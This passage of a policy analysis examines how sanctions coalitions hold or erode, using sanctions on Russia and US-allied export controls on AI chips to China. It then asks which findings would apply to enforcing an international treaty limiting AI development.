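Exporters who have found other customers have less reason to lobby for an end to the sanctions, so the domestic pressure that Drezner expects to build up may instead fade, which could make the sanctions easier to keep. But the target's companies have also found other trading partners, so, as Morgan and Kobayashi argue, an offer to lift the sanctions is worth less to the target. The sanctions could therefore become less useful for coercion.

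### Coalitions and lone senders

Syropoulos and colleagues used the third release of the GSDB to compare multilateral and unilateral sanctions. The table shows their estimates converted into changes in trade between each sender and target.

| | Multilateral | Unilateral |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sanctions, all years | −74% | −71% |
| Complete sanctions before 1990 | −81% | −34% |
| Complete sanctions from 1990 | −72% | −79% |
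| Partial sanctions, all years | −21% | −6% |

Partial sanctions, which cover only some goods or activities, reduced trade much more when several countries imposed them than when one did. For complete sanctions, coalitions had a clear advantage only before 1990. Syropoulos and colleagues conclude that unilateral complete sanctions have since had the larger effect on trade between the sanctioning country and its target. They suggest that some members of recent coalitions hardly reduced their trade with the target at all. Dai and colleagues also found unilateral sanctions more effective.

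That explanation would fit a decline in enforcement, but the evidence for a decline is weak. If we treat the estimates as independent, neither the fall from 81 to 72 per cent for coalitions nor the later gap between 72 and 79 per cent is statistically significant. The GSDB also counts sanctions by one country on a group of targets as multilateral, which makes the comparison slightly less clear.

A coalition can do far more damage than a lone sender even if each member cuts its trade by a smaller percentage. Suppose a lone sender buys 20 per cent of a target's exports and cuts its purchases by 79 per cent. The target loses 16 per cent of its export sales. If a coalition buys 60 per cent and cuts its purchases by 72 per cent, the target loses 43 per cent, before it finds new customers. An average effect per country pair therefore can't show whether partners are worth having.

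### Russia's trade after 2022

The first trade figures after Russia's invasion of Ukraine seemed to show that the European coalition had failed. Syropoulos and colleagues compared trade from March to August 2022 with trade in the same months of 2021.

| Change in value | Imports from Russia | Exports to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | +50% | −48% |
| United States | −53% | −85% |

Imports more than doubled in Austria, Italy, Hungary, Greece and Slovenia, and fell by half in Sweden and Denmark. But the early sanctions did not cover most energy, and prices had risen sharply. A country that bought 20 per cent less gas at twice the price would have spent 60 per cent more on it. The rise in imports shows how much the coalition left out of its sanctions, but doesn't show that members were breaking them.

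*The Global Sanctions Data Base - Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) uses trade data up to the end of 2023. It estimates that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the sanctioning states by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with other states. That is only slightly more than the 21 per cent that Syropoulos and colleagues estimated for the much narrower sanctions of 2014.

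The 24 per cent estimate is for the fall in the sanctioning states' trade with Russia relative to other countries' trade with Russia, so we can't work out from it alone how much trade the sanctioning states gave up. The estimate would be 24 per cent if their trade with Russia fell by 24 per cent and other countries' trade with Russia stayed the same. It would also be 24 per cent if their trade fell by only 9 per cent and other countries' trade rose by 20 per cent. Russia's total trade would be very different in the two cases.

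The effect also varied among senders. American and Canadian sanctions reduced trade with Russia the most, and British and Japanese sanctions the least. Within the EU, the reductions were largest for Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland, and among the smallest for Malta, Estonia and Latvia. Estonia and Latvia are among Russia's harshest critics, so the size of the reduction is not a reliable measure of a government's commitment. As in 2014, the differences may reflect what each country traded with Russia.

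Russia found other customers. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, quote an estimate that China and India took nearly 75 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 per cent in 2021. Some of this is ordinary trade diversion, in which a seller that loses one market sends its goods to another. But Yalcin and colleagues found that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than diversion would explain. They infer that trading with those countries had become cheaper for Russia, and say the benefit might outweigh its losses from sanctions. They have not shown that it did, and they warn that their estimates are relative and that wartime trade data may be unreliable.

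### Adaptation or defection

A recovery in a target's trade doesn't by itself show that the coalition is falling apart, because the explanation depends on where the goods come from. Suppose a coalition used to sell a target 100 machines a year, and a ban cuts this to 20. Three years later the target is getting 90 machines a year. The additional machines could have come from coalition members or from countries outside the coalition.

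| Source of the 90 machines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 20 from the coalition, and 70 from other countries or the target's own factories | The target has adapted |
| 20 from the coalition directly, and 70 that its firms first sold to a neighbouring country | Firms are busting the sanctions |
| 90 from the coalition directly | Members have stopped enforcing the ban or have granted exemptions |

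The target's total imports are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which explanation is right. The coalition's direct exports would differ only in the third case. To tell the first two apart, investigators would also need the neighbour's trade records and, ideally, the machines' serial numbers.

Adaptation can also happen inside the target country. Felbermayr and colleagues describe research finding that sanctions on Iran raised its output in some agricultural sectors by up to 30 per cent. They conclude that targets adapt better with time, which weakens the sanctions even if every sender keeps its promises. Iacoviello adds that tightening sanctions gradually gives the target time to develop substitutes.

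The remedies differ too. Stricter customs checks help against smuggling, and side payments may keep a reluctant member from resuming sales, but neither does much about a new factory in the target country or a supplier that never joined the coalition. In those cases, the coalition has to recruit the supplier or find a restriction that is harder to avoid. Iacoviello's example of such a restriction is the 2011 and 2012 sanctions on Iran, which targeted payments to its central bank instead of the ships that carried its oil.

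Adaptation may still lead to defection later, if firms in the coalition win an exemption because outside competitors have taken their customers. An observer who looked at the trade figures only after the exemption might blame the coalition for a recovery that began outside it.

### Public opinion and sanctions fatigue

Elliott and Hufbauer's idea of sanctions fatigue implies that public support will fall as domestic costs attract more attention. Polls on sanctions against Russia offer only limited evidence of this. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of EU respondents who approved of economic sanctions on Russia fell from about 80 per cent in spring 2022 to the low seventies by 2023, and was still about 72 per cent in spring 2025.

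Support therefore fell somewhat in the first year or so and then levelled off, whereas steady fatigue would have kept lowering it. Part of the early drop may not be real, because the first figure comes from a separate survey with a different method. The average could also hide a change in how strongly people feel, since someone who moves from strong to mild approval still counts as a supporter.

One reason for the stability may be that sanctions tend to have small and short-lived economic effects on senders. Felbermayr and colleagues draw this conclusion from earlier research, and explain it partly by the fact that senders are usually larger than their targets and choose which measures to impose. If voters react mainly to costs, fatigue should be worst early on, which fits the finding of Caetano and colleagues that senders are most likely to capitulate in the first few years.

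Polls alone can't separate the effect of cost from the effect of time, because both change at once. A survey experiment can, by randomly giving respondents different descriptions of the same sanctions. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents support an embargo when they aren't told its cost, and 55 per cent do when they are told it raises heating bills. The 15-point difference is the effect of mentioning the cost. It would not be evidence of fatigue, which means that support falls over time even when the cost stays the same. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to vary how long respondents are told the embargo has lasted. They could vary the number of partners or the harm to civilians in the same way.

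Even an accurate survey of public support for sanctions poorly predicts what governments will do. In the spring and summer of 2022, when approval was near its highest, the EU was spending more on Russian goods than a year earlier. Respondents could approve of sanctions in general without being willing to give up Russian gas, which their governments had not asked them to do.

A single government's veto could have ended the economic sanctions, even with a majority of more than 70 per cent across the EU in favour of them. Voters who want sanctions to continue also have almost no way of knowing how carefully customs officers are checking cargoes, so a government can satisfy them by renewing the law while doing little to enforce it.

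## Export controls on AI chips as a working coalition

Since October 2022, the United States and several allies have restricted China's access to the chips that AI developers need and to the machines that make them. This is the closest existing case of a coalition limiting a country's AI capability. Each government adopted its controls under its own law, sometimes under American pressure. However, the controls do not enforce any agreement on AI, and China never promised to limit its AI development.

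### A few firms in five places

The coalition can be small because a few firms dominate each stage of production. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory they use. Chip factories also need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light and most of the older type, which uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light.

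| Government | Main firms | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Applied Materials | Advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines |
| Netherlands | ASML | EUV machines and the better DUV machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Exports to listed Chinese firms, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Little of its own aimed at China; American rules cover its most advanced memory |

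American rules reach Taiwan and South Korea because the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

The controls mainly aim to constrain China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials tied the rules to national security adviser Jake Sullivan's remark that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". China could not end the controls by making a concession, because the United States had not asked for one.

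It is hard to judge whether export controls have loosened, because the American lead they protect is relative. If American chips double in performance, the United States can let China buy chips twice as good as before and keep the same proportional lead. In a January press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, making the similar argument that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

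### Tightening, then loosening

The Dutch have barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). In 2023 they added the best DUV machines to the ban, and Japan introduced its own equipment controls. That October the United States extended its rules to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits.

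In September 2024 the Dutch government updated its own rules and took over the licensing of two older DUV models from the United States, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary by Amuse on X that opposes further pressure on allies. Allies cooperate in this way partly to regain control of their own exports. In December 2024 the United States restricted advanced memory.

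The next tightening, the AI diffusion rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, never took effect. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal rescission to November 2026.

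The United States also began to loosen existing controls. In April 2025 it had blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to license the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, and AMD a comparable chip, for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra, 2026).

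The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. Officials had previously refused such exports by default, but would now consider each application on its merits. Shipments of a chip model to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples.

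### Approved, shipped and delivered

The best figures on what followed come from licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the numbers of chips requested and approved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The last two figures in the table below come from Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters for the chips in Hong Kong.

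| Stage | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips that companies asked to export to China | 3.4 million |
| Chips that the United States approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 |
| Approved chips shipped by May 2026 | None |
| H200s shipped by 14 July | "Minimal" |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion |
| H200s in Hong Kong awaiting entry to mainland China | About 600,000 |

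Exports had therefore grown well beyond "minimal" by October, though they were still only about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the estimate of chips in Hong Kong. If the sales had included all those chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the estimate is too high.

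The chips were waiting because Beijing wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused to accept them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences, which required companies to keep most of the chips the United States allowed them to buy outside the mainland.

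The low delivery numbers are therefore poor evidence that the coalition held. The United States had approved hundreds of thousands of chips and the target had turned many of them away, but deliveries alone could make it look as if the United States had kept its ban.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and did not explain why. The January rule remained in place, so the government could still approve sales.

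### The primary sender loosened first

In theories of backsliding, secondary senders are usually the weak members of a coalition because they care less about the dispute. Here, however, the United States, the primary sender, loosened its measures first. The coalition's membership did not shrink, but the coalition is weak in several other ways.

| Development | Who was responsible | Classification |
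|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | United States | A tightening that never began |
| H20 and H200 sales permitted, 2025 and 2026 | United States | Backsliding by narrowing the measures |
| Chinese firms rent restricted chips abroad | Data centres in third countries | A gap in coverage, at least as officials then enforced the rules |
| Smugglers take chips to China | Firms and intermediaries | Sanctions busting |

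Drezner's explanation for backsliding still fits, but here the pressure comes from the primary sender's own industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Bapat and Kwon's model also predicts that a government will enforce sanctions weakly when its firms dominate the target's market.

American law let the Bureau issue the January rule without prior public consultation, a vote in Congress or an ally's consent.

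The American government was also divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet in November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies, and its press release stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual statement as a sign of a split between agencies.

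The Dutch government did not relax its controls when the United States did, but the American sales gave Europeans a grievance. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), complained that Washington wanted to block sales of European machines to China while American firms sold AI chips there. European governments made much the same complaint about American grain sales during the 1982 pipeline dispute.

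One possible reply is that the two goods differ. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a lithography machine helps a factory make chips for years. A government that wants to keep China dependent on foreign chips could therefore sell it chips and ban the machines without contradicting itself. It would still be asking its allies to bear more of the cost.

### What the controls cost allied firms

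The controls did not at first reduce ASML's sales to China. Chinese customers accounted for about 15 per cent of its equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. They accounted for 29.1 per cent of its total sales, including servicing, in 2025 and 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

Part of this rise and fall may come from stockpiling. A factory that needs 20 machines a year and expects a ban in two years might buy 80 before the ban instead of 40. Its supplier would sell more than usual before the ban and less afterwards, so sales in either period alone would not show what the ban cost the supplier.

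The shortage of Nvidia's chips limits how much revenue it loses to the controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said unmet demand for newer chips would prevent any effect on total revenue. If she is right, the controls cost the United States unusually little while chips are scarce, and pressure to loosen them may grow once supply meets demand.

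The MATCH Act, a proposed American law, would raise the cost to allies. The Senate version would give the United States 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to persuade allies to match its limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would, under certain conditions, have to restrict the foreign machines itself. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron rely on China for a larger share of their revenue than ASML does.

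The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure the act did not pass (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The European Commission also opposed it. In early December, Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

The dispute is about authority as well as money. A Dutch spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, says Europe's main security concern is Russia rather than China. Drezner's theory would predict that the Dutch will accept smaller losses than the Americans to constrain China, because they expect less conflict with it.

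### No organisation to settle disputes

The coalition has no equivalent of COCOM, whose members could veto one another's requests to export controlled goods. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no such veto, so allies had no formal way to object to the American H200 sales.

The lack of an organisation also let the United States act at once in 2022, without waiting for unanimous consent. But the United States then had to bargain separately with each ally, and it is now considering a law that would threaten some of them.

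### Have the controls held?

The evidence that export controls have held is strongest for chipmaking machines. China has had to make AI chips without EUV lithography, so SMIC uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Hindustan Times reports an industry estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, which means SMIC would need twice as many wafers to get the same number of usable chips. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. Higher costs and real difficulty would count as an effective constraint by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's standard.

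The United States has also closed some gaps. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to supply data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies access to computing power above a set limit. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned buyers.

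The case that the controls have eroded is strongest for chips. The United States approved about a quarter of the chips in the licence applications. Of those approved, 272,000, or 31 per cent, were for four companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* points out that three of the four were not on the list when officials approved their licences.

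Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly cover renting out computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia then grew quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that the rules always prohibited the practice, although it earlier advised that such services fell outside its regulations.

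Enforcement was weak in at least one important case. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating suspected smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues describe, the department handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers made contact. A spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. The department did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026. A week later, Huang accepted in testimony that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it expected to divert them.

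Even the machine controls left China room to adapt. By one estimate it has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, many of which it could buy legally. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The controls probably sped up this growth by giving Chinese toolmakers a protected market, but China was already subsidising the industry, so the controls can't explain all of it.

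The evidence suggests that the controls on chipmaking machines have worked better than those on chips. It is much less certain how much computing power China has gained despite both, because licence records omit smuggled chips and figures for deliveries to China omit chips rented abroad.

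## Which variables would carry over to limits on AI development

The chip controls restrict what China can buy but leave the governments that impose them free to build any AI system they like. An international limit on AI development would also bind its own members, and they would need a way to deal with a state that broke it. Several groups of researchers have drafted such agreements, and some drafts rely on sanctions or on excluding violators from trade.

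### How the proposals would punish violators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) made an early proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum standards on civilian AI. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

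A country might have to write these trade bans into its own law to be certified. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem of collective action, because governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. In Drezner's account, a coalition would rather not punish a member that leaves, since it would lose another trading partner by doing so, but under this scheme the punishment would already be law.

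However, someone would still have to withdraw the certificate. Members would lose little by decertifying a small state, but decertifying the United States or China would cut them off from one of the largest markets for AI products, so they would have a strong reason to overlook its violations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The treaty would ban training any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips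 to be in a monitored facility.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members would first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. The Council could only call for sanctions, so each government would decide whether to impose them.

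In newer work, researchers expect less from sanctions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO. Violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, but he thinks material penalties would do little to constrain great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and find export controls on AI chips in three.

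### No such agreement is in force

No known agreement in force both limits AI development and sets penalties between states. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding instrument among the international ones it surveys. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than how powerful AI systems may become.

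The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026 without reaching a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned a channel for reporting incidents. The channel was not yet working by mid-November. American technology companies signed a White House accord in September, but it is voluntary and binds no foreign government.

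The presidents met again in November and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The evidence on sanctions therefore can't be tested against an AI agreement. It can only suggest how one might function, and some variables that matter for sanctions would work differently under limits on AI.

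### Conflict and cost

The United States and China expect much future conflict with each other, and in Drezner's theory a target that expects such conflict concedes little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

But a shared limit is easier to accept than an ordinary demand, because the other side gives something up as well. In the earlier fishing example, a rival that conceded rights worth 60 lost 108, because it also minded the sender's gain. If the sender had to give up something worth 60 too, the rival would count 48 of that as its own gain, for a net loss of 12. Expected conflict therefore matters less when a state decides whether to sign such an agreement than when it decides whether to give in to sanctions.

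As in other sanctions coalitions, the states that bear the highest costs should be the most tempted to leave. But members of an AI agreement would bear the cost of obeying the limit themselves as well as the cost of sanctioning violators. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A government could avoid both kinds of cost by leaving, whereas Argentina had only grain sales to gain.

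### Which states are needed, and who can authorise sanctions

In the sensitivity analysis of TIES, the number of senders had no reliable effect on whether sanctions succeeded. For a limit on AI, which states took part would matter more than how many. Some are essential because they supply chips or chipmaking machines, and others because they could build advanced AI themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

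Backing from an international organisation is usually associated with success, but the United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) makes the same point about nuclear non-proliferation, where permanent members can shield themselves and their allies.

The MIRI draft has a similar gap. Its Executive Council decides by consensus, and the article on disputes doesn't take away an accused member's vote. China or the United States could therefore block a finding against itself or an inspection of one of its data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by letting any member take Protective Actions on credible evidence, subject to later review. But sanctions against either country would then come from an ad hoc coalition, the kind of coalition that did worst in Drezner's regressions.

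A mandate could still help against other states. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a third country, neither would have a reason to veto the mandate.

### Rules for continuing, and the demand itself

The default rule should matter for an AI limit just as it does for the EU's sanctions on Russia. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, and amendments need the Council's consensus, so a government that wanted looser limits could not get them by refusing to vote. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would hold a review conference every three years.

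Any member could still leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. A government that leaves to build more powerful AI is unlikely to do that willingly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

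Finke prefers a fixed period, after which a new organisation would say when development could safely continue. He recommends a notice period of four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Most treaties set a longer period, but four months would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up. He also warns that developers who expected the limit to expire would prepare in the meantime, much as Chinese factories may have stockpiled machines ahead of export controls.

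Sanctions to enforce limits on AI would mostly aim to constrain violators and outsiders by keeping them from getting enough computing power to build dangerous AI, whatever those states thought of the agreement. The UN's record on constraint doesn't directly apply, because the Targeted Sanctions Consortium counts a constraint as effective when it makes an activity more costly and difficult. If a state still built dangerous AI, but two years later and at three times the cost, the sanctions would count as effective by that standard even though the limit had failed.

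Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions ended sooner when senders stated clearly what the target had to do. A FLOP threshold is about as clear as a demand can be. But the MIRI draft also restricts research into better algorithms and chips, which is much harder to define, and the draft's thresholds would change as the technology did. The conditions for lifting the limit are vaguer still. One possible condition is expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Finke explains that conditions closely tied to the real danger are usually hard to verify, and that an easily verified condition such as a date may have little to do with it.

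### Seeing violations and surviving elections

A banned training run would be harder to detect than Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which everyone could see. Training takes place inside a building, and the computers used for banned training look much like those used for permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed to run 10,000 H100s. The MIRI draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, about 600 times fewer.

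Sales records help fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific facilities, although it was looking only for large facilities. Inspectors with legal powers should do better, but an honest member could still doubt whether its partners were complying. According to theories of contagion, such doubt can be enough to make it leave.

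In the study by Attia and colleagues, a change of leader raised the rate at which sanctioning states gave in, and there is no obvious reason for AI to be an exception. The Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule within months of taking office. MIRI's limit might have to last for decades. If each new American president had a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing, the United States would have a 59 per cent chance of still being a member after five presidents. That figure leaves out changes of leader in other countries.

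| Variable | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future conflict | In altered form | Rivals may accept a limit that binds both, but have more reason to cheat |
| Cost to senders | As it stands | Members that lose more are more likely to leave, and they also bear the cost of the limit |
| Number of essential states | In altered form | What matters is which states supply chips or could build advanced AI |
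| Institutional mandate | Not for UN sanctions on the United States or China; in altered form for other targets | Both can veto a mandate against themselves, but might agree on one against a third state |
| Continuation rule | As it stands | The default decides what a single objector can do |
| Aim | In altered form | A constraint that only raises costs may not be enough |
| Number and clarity of demands | As it stands | A threshold is clear, but research bans and conditions for ending the limit are not |
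| Visibility of violations | In altered form | Members have to find a violation before they can punish it |
| Change of leaders | As it stands | A long agreement has to survive many elections and successions |

### Sanctions on great powers

The United States or China would be the state most able to break an AI limit, so evidence about sanctions on great powers is the most relevant. Counting the American and Chinese cases in TIES would not help much, because nearly half of all its cases are trade disputes. A European threat over steel tariffs, for example, would count as sanctions on the United States. HSE lists both the decades of COCOM export controls and the 15-month grain embargo as cases against the Soviet Union, although they had little else in common.

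Five of the coalitions described in earlier sections targeted the Soviet Union, Russia or China: COCOM, the grain embargo, the pipeline sanctions, the sanctions on Russia since 2014 and the chip controls. None has won a major political concession, though that was hardly the aim of COCOM or the chip controls. Both had some success in denying their targets advanced technology. These well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they fit the view that sanctions may slow a great power without changing its policies.

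In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, the main target of their embargo, because it supported Israel. They lifted the embargo five months later without getting the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded.

### A limit that can't lapse

The longer a coercive coalition lasts, the more likely it is to succeed, because the target has to give in only once. A limit on AI development has to hold every year, so the chance that it fails at some point grows with time. If a sanctions target has a 10 per cent chance of giving in each year, the chance that it does so within ten years is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). If an AI limit has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts ten years is 35 per cent (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

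A limit becomes less likely to hold as more states become able to break it. If each capable state independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, a limit that depends on two states has a 67 per cent chance of holding for 20 years. With ten states, the chance falls to 13 per cent.

Every breach is final in these examples, which is too pessimistic if members can find a project and shut it down before it finishes. But some breaches would be hard to reverse. A coalition that lets oil through for a month can close the border again, and the target will eventually run short. An AI model trained during a month's lapse would still exist afterwards, and people could copy it.

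### A capability that gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> after a little over four years. Under the MIRI draft, training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs no approval or monitoring. A run that now needs 10,000 H100s would need 16 after about six years.

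This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If research controls slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> would take about 11 years instead of four. The past trend may not continue, and Scher and colleagues warn that a single invention could produce roughly two years of progress at once.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a policy stops working because AI development needs less computation. They expect searches for hidden chips to fail first, since a small facility looks like any other building. Inspecting known facilities and tracking new chips should work for longer, though at a rising cost.

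COCOM had an easier task because it was protecting a technological lead, so it could release older machines as better ones appeared. Members of an agreement meant to prevent a particular danger from AI would instead have to keep tightening its limits to maintain the same protection. Under the MIRI draft, technical staff could lower the thresholds, but either the United States or China could veto the change, and an emergency change would last only 30 days without the Council's approval. The agreement could therefore weaken each year without any member leaving it or breaking its rules.

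### Why sanctions data can't forecast how long an agreement would last

In TIES, 95 per cent of cases with a known end date ended within 8.92 years, but this does not mean that an AI agreement has a 5 per cent chance of lasting longer.

Many TIES cases ended because the target gave in. In an AI agreement, that would mean a violator had returned to compliance and the limit had remained in force. TIES also includes threats and trade disputes, most of which have little in common with a security agreement between rivals. The figure also leaves out unfinished cases.

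TIES also measures how long individual sanctions last, not how long the agreement they enforce lasts. Suppose an AI agreement lasts 30 years, and its members impose sanctions ten times, for six months each, until the violator complies. TIES would record ten cases that each ended within a year, and a researcher might think the agreement had been fragile. If the threat of sanctions were enough to keep every member compliant, TIES would record no imposed sanctions.

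In the study by Caetano and colleagues, senders openly gave up at a rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, which is a somewhat better guide. A coalition that faced this same risk every year would have a 49 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. That figure is only an illustration, because the rate comes from sanctions with many different aims and excludes both weak settlements and lapses in enforcement.

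Finke looks to treaties instead, including agreements on nuclear and biological weapons and on the ozone layer. Some have lasted for decades. None of the treaties he surveyed includes conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

### Are sanctions the wrong tool?

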